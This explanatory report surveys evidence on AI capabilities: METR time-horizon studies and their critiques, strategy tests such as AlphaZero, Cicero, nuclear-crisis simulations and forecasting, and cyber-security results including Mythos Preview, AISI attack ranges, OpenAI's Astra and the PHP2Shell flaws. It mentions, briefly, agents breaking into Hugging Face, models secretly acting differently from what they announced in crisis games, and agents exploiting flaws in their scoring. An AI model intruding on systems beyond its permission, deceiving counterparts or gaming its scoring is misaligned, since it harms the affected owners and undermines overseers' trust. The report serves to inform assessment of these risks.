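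A change to a program can pass every test and still be hard to read, repeat existing code, or ignore the project's conventions. In March 2026, Parker Whitfill and colleagues at METR published a study in which maintainers of real software projects reviewed AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) attributes the rejections to poor code quality and broken conventions.

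If that share held generally, an agent that passed 80% of its tests would produce acceptable work only 40% of the time. But the agents had no chance to revise their code after criticism, as a human contributor normally would, and they used older models than today's. The study is therefore good evidence that automatic tests overstate how much finished work an agent produces, but weaker evidence that the agents couldn't have finished the work with a little guidance.

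METR measured usefulness more directly in a randomised trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current agents. The developers' misjudgement is still a reason to be careful with surveys in which people estimate their own gains.

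The trial was difficult to repeat. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), developers held back tasks that suited AI and ran several agents at once. Without the tasks where AI saves the most time, the trial would underestimate the benefit. Running agents in parallel makes it hard to tell how long any one task took. The newer pilot with Fable 5 avoids the selection problem by giving everyone the same task, but it lacks the variety of real work.

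Records from inside AI companies also show a gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that would take people two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks such records discredit forecasts based on METR's graph. He compares horizons at 80% success and finds that extrapolations from the graph are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matched models. For the best models in September, his ratio is 133 and the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

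These ratios probably exaggerate the gap. Naam uses METR-style horizons inferred from another index of AI capability rather than measured by METR. METR had also confirmed that every task in its original set was possible, whereas an employee may give an agent a task that nobody could complete from the instructions. Such tasks lower the success rate at every length and shorten the 80% horizon most. If one delegated task in five were impossible, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80%. The internal figures still show that a long horizon on tidy tasks does not guarantee reliability on short, messy ones.

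### Is the time-horizon graph wrong?

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the graph. Many of his objections concern the human timings. METR found its testers mainly through its staff's professional contacts and had only about three successful timings per task. It also paid testers by the hour, with bonuses for success and for being fastest, so most of them could earn more by working slowly.

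METR's testers also lacked background knowledge. In a small comparison on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If a task takes a contractor five hours and a maintainer one, it is misleading to say that an AI that completes it did five hours of human work. The right comparison depends on the use. For a company that wants to replace its own experienced engineers, the maintainer's time is the relevant one.

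METR's main answer is that the trend would hold even if its absolute times were far off. If every task really took a tenth of METR's figure, all the horizons would be ten times too long, but they would still double at the same rate. A tenfold error equals about 3.3 doublings, so AI would reach a given level about two years later than the graph implies under the old seven-month trend, or about one year later at the current rate. That's a big difference for anyone planning safeguards.

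Witkin replies that the errors may not be uniform. If specialists would finish the long tasks much faster but the short ones only slightly faster, correcting the times would flatten the curve and lengthen the doubling time. METR's published error range doesn't cover this possibility, because it treats the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with uncertain human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

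The same analysis found an error in the opposite direction, because METR ignores failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Including those attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled testers had worked on the harder tasks, a pattern that might change the doubling time. Witkin therefore has a good case against treating any one horizon as exact, but a much weaker case against the overall trend.

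Witkin also points out that METR drew most of its test from a larger collection of tasks, about a third of which have public solutions, and models may have memorised these. METR keeps most of its task content private to limit this. The objection is weaker for tasks METR wrote recently, but those too will become easier to memorise if they spread.

Another objection is that the tasks are too tidy, because they have clear goals and automatic scoring and rarely involve other people, scarce resources or mistakes that can't be undone. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 aspects of "messiness", and Witkin notes that no model scored above 30% on the messier half. METR replies that performance improved at a similar rate on both halves, with no sign of a plateau. But even the messier tasks could be scored automatically, so comparing the halves can't show whether research judgement is improving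 as fast. The November tasks begin to address this, and their results support the critics' view of how able the models are.

Converting scores to hours also causes problems. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that AI capability has no scale on which each step represents an equal improvement. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. METR's formula doesn't use release dates, so the trend isn't built into it.

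The choice of tasks can still affect the measured rate. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because horizon estimates went down for older models and up for newer ones. GPT-5's rose by 55%. *How to game the METR plot* warns that luck or narrow training on the few long tasks can raise a model's result a lot. The 3.6-month figure comes from another new set of tasks, so it may differ from the earlier rates partly because the test changed, as well as because progress sped up.

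### Which skills are already superhuman

METR and Anthropic compare AI with skilled people who have hours or days to work. An AI that beats them isn't necessarily superhuman, because the best specialists might still do better.

Optimising a small, well-specified program is the clearest candidate for superhuman skill. Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up, compared with the skilled researcher's fourfold one, so it would probably also beat the best experts if they had the same few hours. The outcome is much less certain if the experts have more time, or if specialists have already refined the code for years.

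On longer programming tasks that a computer can check, the best models are at least comparable to skilled professionals. A 50% success rate is close to the human rate in the original study, where 286 of 558 timed human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. AI can also make many attempts in parallel, so an unreliable agent can still be very useful where an automatic check picks out the good ones, though without such a check somebody has to find the failures.

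AI is not yet superhuman at writing software that maintainers will accept without changes, or at general work at a research organisation. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Research judgement is harder to compare with human skill. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had made a poor choice, showed models only the work up to that point, and had them propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's proposal to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. The increase is evidence that models are improving at small decisions within a project. It doesn't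 show that they have better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic selected only moments when the researchers had chosen badly. Anthropic still counts the larger decision of which project to pursue among its researchers' advantages.

AI is therefore furthest ahead in building and running experiments and furthest behind in deciding which ones are worth the compute. How much this speeds up a whole laboratory depends on how often its staff wait for each kind of work. Tests on separate tasks can't measure that, so METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on evidence from inside the company.

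## Tests of strategy and long-range planning

Strategic skill is the ability to reach distant goals when other people or systems may get in the way. It involves anticipating what others will do, planning over long periods, acting under uncertainty, and allocating limited resources such as money, time or soldiers. All of this takes judgement, which METR found to be models' weakest area. No single test covers the whole skill. Chess, for example, involves no hidden information, and forecasters don't have to act on their predictions. A high score on one kind of test may therefore be a poor guide to performance on the others.

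### Self-play and AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the clearest case of a machine surpassing humans at strategy. It learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play, or playing against itself. It started with the rules and random moves, and never saw a human game. Its neural network learned to estimate which moves were promising and who would win. Better estimates improved its search for moves, and training on the results of that search improved the estimates.

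AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after about four hours of training, though it used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate its training games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 and drew the other 72. Chess programs had been stronger than the best human players for about a decade by then, so AlphaZero was far stronger than any of them.

Self-play suited these games unusually well. The rules never changed, so AlphaZero could play millions of practice games that were exactly like real ones. Every game had a clear result, which gave the program a reliable score to learn from. The games also have only two players, with directly opposed interests. A strong enough strategy in such a game works against any opponent, so AlphaZero didn't need a model of how people think. Eurisko's winning fleets likewise came from simulated battles under fixed rules.

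A system that learns strategy this way can be superhuman against normal opponents and still lose to one that has searched for its weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program that also learned by self-play, and these programs beat it in more than 97% of games. They won by steering KataGo into positions it misjudged, though they weren't otherwise good at Go.

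### Cicero and negotiation

The board game Diplomacy is much less suited to self-play. Seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate in private, make non-binding promises, and then reveal their moves at the same time. Researchers at Meta first tried self-play on versions without negotiation. It produced superhuman play in a two-player version, but with seven players the program developed a style incompatible with that of programs trained on human games. When players can form alliances, a good move depends on what the others expect, and a program trained by self-play can learn expectations that people don't share.

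Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, therefore learned from people too. Its language model, trained on about 40,000 online games, read the players' messages. A separate planning program used the board and the conversations to predict every player's moves, and then chose a plan. The language model wrote messages to fit that plan, and filters removed any that made no sense or would have harmed Cicero's position.

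Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy against 82 people in an online league. It averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. This was strong human-level play, but it didn't show that Cicero was better than the best players. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) later found that Cicero consistently outplayed people but had difficulty with persuasion and deception. Its results are therefore better evidence of skill at planning than at negotiation.

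### Language models in simulated crises

Newer experiments put general-purpose language models in charge of imaginary countries. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and simulated accidents occasionally made an action more extreme than the one the model had chosen.

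Claude won eight of its 12 games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini won four. This ranking is weak evidence of skill, because a player with even odds would win at least eight of 12 games about 19% of the time. The results differed more between games with and without a deadline. Without one, Claude won all six of its games and GPT-5.2 lost all four. With one, Claude won two of six and GPT-5.2 won six of eight. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole change.

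The models showed some strategic skill. At low stakes, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, which built trust. Once the crisis reached nuclear levels, it often went further than it had announced. But the models could misread an opponent who changed course. In one game, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns, and on the last turn Gemini predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war.

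A model can win such a game without showing good statecraft, and a real leader might regard some of the victories as catastrophes. Each model reached the level of tactical nuclear use in at least 64% of its games, and none ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Models played both sides, so the tournament has no human baseline. Payne describes an earlier study in which Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. The comparison doesn't show who made the better decisions, because nobody knows how the crisis would have ended.

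### Simulated businesses

Running a business tests whether an agent can allocate resources sensibly over a long period. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents manage 20 vending machines at five types of site for 180 simulated days. Four of the five models tested did worse than a program that controlled stock by fixed rules. Dividing each model's returns by the cost of running it also changed the ranking.

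Most of the models in this test couldn't match a program following simple rules over six months, which is a low standard for a strategist. Because the baseline is a program, the result doesn't show how the models compare with a human manager.

An earlier test, Vending-Bench (2025) by Andon Labs, did include a human baseline, but it came from one person who played once. That person started with $500 and finished with $844, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200. Every model also had runs that went badly wrong, for example because it forgot an order or misread a delivery schedule. One attempt by one person is too little to show that the model was better than people in general, let alone experienced managers.

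### Forecasting against experts

Forecasting has much better human comparisons. The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions, on subjects from elections to car deliveries. In the spring 2026 round, they had 99 scored questions in common. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves, while the bots couldn't see their forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

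100 × ln(p_bots ÷ p_pros)

where each p is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 50% and the professionals 60%, the bots score −18. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the team of the ten best bots averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The bots initially gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, but just over a year later they gave it only about 0.3% less. The remaining gap could be due to chance, though the results are also compatible with a modest advantage for either side. In spring, the 95% range ran from −4.87 to 2.37.

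The best individual people may still be ahead of the bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer round, and people took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. The result also depends on which bots are chosen, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described several AI systems as statistically indistinguishable from them. The leading system, by the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

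But the superforecasters had last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so comparing them with newer AI systems requires statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI keeps improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment employs superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness. The Metaculus tournaments don't have this problem because humans and AI systems answer the questions in the same period. They also found near parity, which makes the ForecastBench result more credible.

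Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters on the ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Dominus (2026) points out that forecasters receive the market price along with each of these questions. By August, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had scored worse than that price, and none had beaten it after a correction for the number tested. A system that simply copied the price would have done very well, so a high rank on these questions is weak evidence of original insight.

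Trading profits would be stronger evidence, because a trader has to beat the market price to make money. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a claim by the founder of one forecasting company that its AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months. Founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it, so a few success stories can't show how well these systems usually do.

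An AI that forecast as well as people would have shown only part of the skill that strategy requires. Metaculus questions usually resolve within a few months, so they test short-range prediction. Forecasters are also given the questions, and their forecasts normally don't affect the outcome. Strategists have to decide which questions matter, and their actions change what others do.

### Unfamiliar games without instructions

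ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests whether an AI can make sense of a new situation and act on it. In each game, the agent sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and a set of allowed actions, but no rules or stated goal. It has to experiment to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official evaluations and 55 private ones for a competition.

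*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out a scoring method based on how many actions the agent needs in comparison with people who are new to the game:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If people need 40 actions to finish a level, an AI that needs 80 scores 25%, and one that needs 50 scores 64%. Random trial and error therefore earns very little, even if the AI eventually wins. The score for a level can't exceed 115%, and later levels count for more.

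Official scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores up to July, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) gives those for September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
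| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. This difference explains only part of Astra's high score, although Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the score to it. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that similar changes tripled the scores of GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.33% on the public games, and tripling that gives about 40%. Most of the rise beyond that probably came from a better model.

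The setup matters, though. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, this method scored about 99% on the public games. They used the stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which raised the total somewhat. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open-weight model that scored 75.56 in the competition's public ranking while running on a single chip without internet access, so the skill is not confined to the leading companies' largest models.

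It is less clear how much of this skill is strategic. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) attributes performance on ARC-AGI-3 mainly to perception rather than planning. If that's right, part of the rise came from models getting better at recognising objects in a grid of numbers.

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested on 96% of the levels. This puts it well above a typical beginner, a much lower standard than the best human experts. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the result impressive but expects the model to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. The games also leave out much of what makes strategy difficult, since nobody tries to deceive the player and the rules don't change in response to the player's actions.

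### Why real strategy is harder to train and measure than code

Code can fail a test within seconds, but a company that enters a new market may wait years to learn whether it chose well. It can't go back and try the alternative, and a good decision can still turn out badly because of a recession or a rival's lucky discovery.

Because luck affects results, a fair test needs many attempts. It takes about 200 contests to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, a strategist who wins 60% of evenly matched contests from one who wins 50%. AlphaZero could play that many games very quickly, but 200 five-year business plans in a row would take a thousand years. Many companies could shorten the wait by trying the same system at once, but they would face different conditions and might compete with each other.

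Simulations are faster, but *Business Arena* (2026) describes a trade-off. A simpler simulation is easier to score but leaves out much of what makes business hard in real markets, such as hidden information, changing conditions, decisions that affect each other, and the lack of a single correct course of action. A system trained in it may also learn to exploit the simulation's simplifications, as agents in other experiments have exploited flaws in their scoring.

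Opponents also adapt, so a negotiating tactic may stop working once others recognise it, whereas a sorting algorithm will keep working on the same data. Past results can be misleading, because an opponent can build a reputation in order to exploit it later. Self-play gives an AI an opponent that adapts but may not behave like people, which was the difficulty in Diplomacy.

### Is any present system a superhuman strategist?

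AlphaZero is superhuman at the board games it plays, but no test so far supports calling any AI system superhuman at real-world strategy. The strongest evidence for a general model comes from forecasting, where the best bots now match a team of professionals, though some professionals still beat every bot. The crisis and business simulations have either no human comparison or one too limited to show that the models are better.

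The evidence is also too weak to rule out superhuman strategic skill in the newest models. The crisis tournament used models well behind today's best, and GPT-6 Astra's rise on ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly a result can become outdated. A convincing test would set AI systems against experienced human teams for months, with real uncertainty and many repetitions. The teams would need to know they faced an AI and have time to study its weaknesses, because any serious real-world opponent would study them too.

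## Tests and field results in cyber security

AI's skill at hacking is easier to measure than its skill at strategy, because an attempt to break into a computer usually either works or fails. Governments and AI companies have therefore tested it in detail. Outside the laboratory, AI has found thousands of serious flaws in software that people rely on every day.

### Finding a flaw, exploiting it and completing an attack

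A vulnerability is a mistake in software that could let somebody do things they have no right to do, such as reading private files. Finding one means examining a program and recognising the mistake. Exploiting it means building something that uses the mistake to make the program do what the attacker wants. An attacker usually then has to move from the first computer to others to reach a goal, such as a company's records or control of its whole network.

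Evaluators score these skills separately because an AI can be good at one and poor at another. Defenders and attackers also need different skills. A defender can repair a flaw without exploiting it, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that an attacker needs to be able to both find flaws and exploit them.

Completing an attack also requires high reliability at each step. If an attack has 32 steps and an agent succeeds at each one 96% of the time, with no second chances, it will complete the whole attack only about 27% of the time (0.96^32 ≈ 0.27). Raising the success rate per step to 98% would nearly double the completion rate, to about 52%.

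### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair it before attackers had similar tools. In June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join.

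*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report from May, gives the first results: most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, and together they had found more than ten thousand. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 as high or critical severity. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. About 91% were real, and 62% were both real and serious. If the rest of the 6,202 are similar, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The progress report includes no comparable check of the ten thousand flaws reported by the partners.

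Maintainers had patched only 75, or 14%, of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software. That share was bound to be low at first, because the industry normally waits 90 days before publishing a flaw. But several maintainers told Anthropic that they could not keep up, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

Anthropic says it withheld Mythos because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He also objects that Anthropic keeps the details secret. Anthropic has a good reason to do so, since details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but outsiders therefore have to rely on tests they can run themselves.

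### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, uses two main kinds of test. In a "capture-the-flag" challenge, a model must break into a prepared target and retrieve hidden text. A "cyber range" is a simulated network where the model must complete a whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

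One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which centres on the technology that controls industrial equipment. It got stuck in the range's ordinary computer systems, so AISI does not treat the failure as evidence that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later, a newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily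 be luck. Finishing Cooling Tower is more informative, because it shows that the model's ability was not limited to one network.

The budget for each attempt also affects these scores. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker with a larger budget might therefore get better results than AISI did.

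The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated the doubling time of AI time horizons on cyber tasks at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. The first rate means nearly threefold growth in a year, and the second nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, but AISI could not tell whether this was a lasting acceleration or a single jump.

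### How large a jump was Mythos?

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. Harder tests showed a clear gap between the two models, which some sceptics had argued were equally capable. Epoch AI attributes this view to some early comparisons that used an older version of Mythos Preview, and to several benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. The jump in exploitation was therefore real, though its size is uncertain.

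The gain in finding flaws is much less clear, because Epoch AI found no suitable public benchmark that was still hard enough. It looked instead at flaws publicly recorded by 21 major organisations. The number of serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and a company that searches harder will find more flaws even with an older model.

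The maintainers of curl, a widely used code library, had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. This is a useful comparison, but curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world and may have had few flaws left to find. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. That is weaker evidence, since recognising a flaw someone else has found may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

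Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding them are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Those advantages could still matter a great deal, because people have to check what the model reports. The model's skill at exploitation makes checking easier, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

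Mozilla judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers, but said it found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. If that is right, AI is already superhuman in how much code it can check, but it is not clear that it finds subtler flaws than the best humans do.

### OpenAI's critical threshold

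OpenAI sorts its models by how much harm their skills could do. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cyber security if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out this level for its forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including in training and testing. It had already paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident that did not involve Astra.

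On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. With experts directing it, Astra discovered new flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and built working exploits.

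These results are impressive, but the published examples cover only a browser and an operating system, while the definition requires "many" systems. The announcement could also serve as advertising for a powerful product. However, the classification had a real downside for the company, which delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the public release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access later. In tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses separate systems to detect misuse. Because OpenAI released Astra to the public, while Anthropic had withheld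 Mythos Preview, OpenAI's approach protects people only as long as the safeguards work.

### Why better programmers become better hackers

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model rather than a specialised hacking tool, and OpenAI reported Astra's advances in programming and cyber security together. The two skills overlap heavily. A good programmer has to understand what code will do in unusual conditions, which is also how people find flaws. An exploit is software, and a long intrusion requires the same persistence and ability to recover from errors as a long programming task.

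Exploitation, like programming, is a verifiable task, so it suits reinforcement learning equally well. The two skills have risen together, which does not prove that one causes the other, because developers may also train models directly on security tasks. But it would be hard to build an excellent AI programmer that could not find flaws in code. Any self-improvement that makes AI better at programming will probably make it better at hacking too, whether or not its developers want that.

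The same gains help with repairs, which also require programming. According to Anthropic, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could work much faster than the open-source maintainers in Project Glasswing because they were fixing their own code.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers found several flaws in PHP in 2024 but could not exploit them, so the maintainers left them unfixed. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif used AI to help build working exploits. Two of the flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, had been in the language for more than a decade. Ferreira (2026) also reports, in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, that a small team of maintainers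 had known of the problem.

People had already found these flaws and judged them harmless, but the new exploits made them dangerous. This shows why the difference between finding a flaw and exploiting it matters. The case also fits Epoch AI's conclusion that AI's recent gains were clearest in exploitation, though human experts worked on these exploits too.

The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, spent months quietly preparing fixes with the largest web hosts before releasing them to everyone on 21 October. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that governments and companies around the world took websites offline that day. ABC News' *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (2026) describes staff working through the night to update their systems.

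Reports differ on how well the secrecy worked. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) describes a broken embargo, while Whittaker thinks the embargo largely held and prevented a wave of hacks. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the patches were released, and says mass activity began soon after their release. These accounts are compatible if the big hosts were mostly safe by the time large numbers of attackers tried to exploit the flaw.

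The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that on 25 October an attacker with suspected links to China took full control of 25 servers in four countries or territories, including three in a network affiliated with the US government. The security firm Dream found AI tools on the attacker's computers and signs that AI had helped write the code. This is good evidence that AI assisted the attack, but it does not show how much of the work AI did or that the attack would have failed without it.

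Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The small number of known victims doesn't settle the question, because the emergency measures may have kept it low. Whittaker also partly credits luck, since the flaws were difficult to exploit.

### Who gains when both sides have the same tools?

If AI helps attackers find flaws and helps defenders fix them, its effect on security depends on which side gains more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that when both sides invest more, attackers may gain at first and defenders later.

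A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds a share p of them. If defenders fix everything they find, attackers can use only the flaws that they found and the defenders missed:

usable flaws = 100 × p × (1 − p)

This number rises until each side finds half of the flaws, and then falls. The result changes if defenders fix only some of the flaws they find. The last column of the table assumes they fix 14%, the share of reported flaws that open-source maintainers had patched in Anthropic's early figures.

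| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable by attackers if defenders fix all they find | Usable by attackers if defenders fix 14% of what they find |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 79 |
| 99% | 1 | 85 |

Excellent tools eventually make the program almost safe if repairs are quick, but if repairs are slow, better tools mostly help the attackers. The 14% comes from the first weeks of the project and is far too pessimistic as a long-run estimate. Even so, the comparison shows that the speed of repair can determine who benefits.

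Defenders can also try to search harder than attackers. The writer Drew Breunig, quoted in Willison (2026), concludes from AISI's results that defenders must spend more on finding exploits than attackers will spend on using them. In the simple model, if attackers find 50% of the flaws while defenders find and fix 90%, attackers can use only 5% of them. One repair can protect all of a large software company's customers, and such a company can afford the search, but a small volunteer project often can't.

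Other differences between attackers and defenders are harder to put into a formula. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several that favour attackers, who need only one success, choose the target and time, and face less bureaucracy, while defenders need systems that work reliably. CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds no single answer to which side AI will favour. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) calls the possible changes significant but difficult to measure.

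### Slow repairs and exposed organisations

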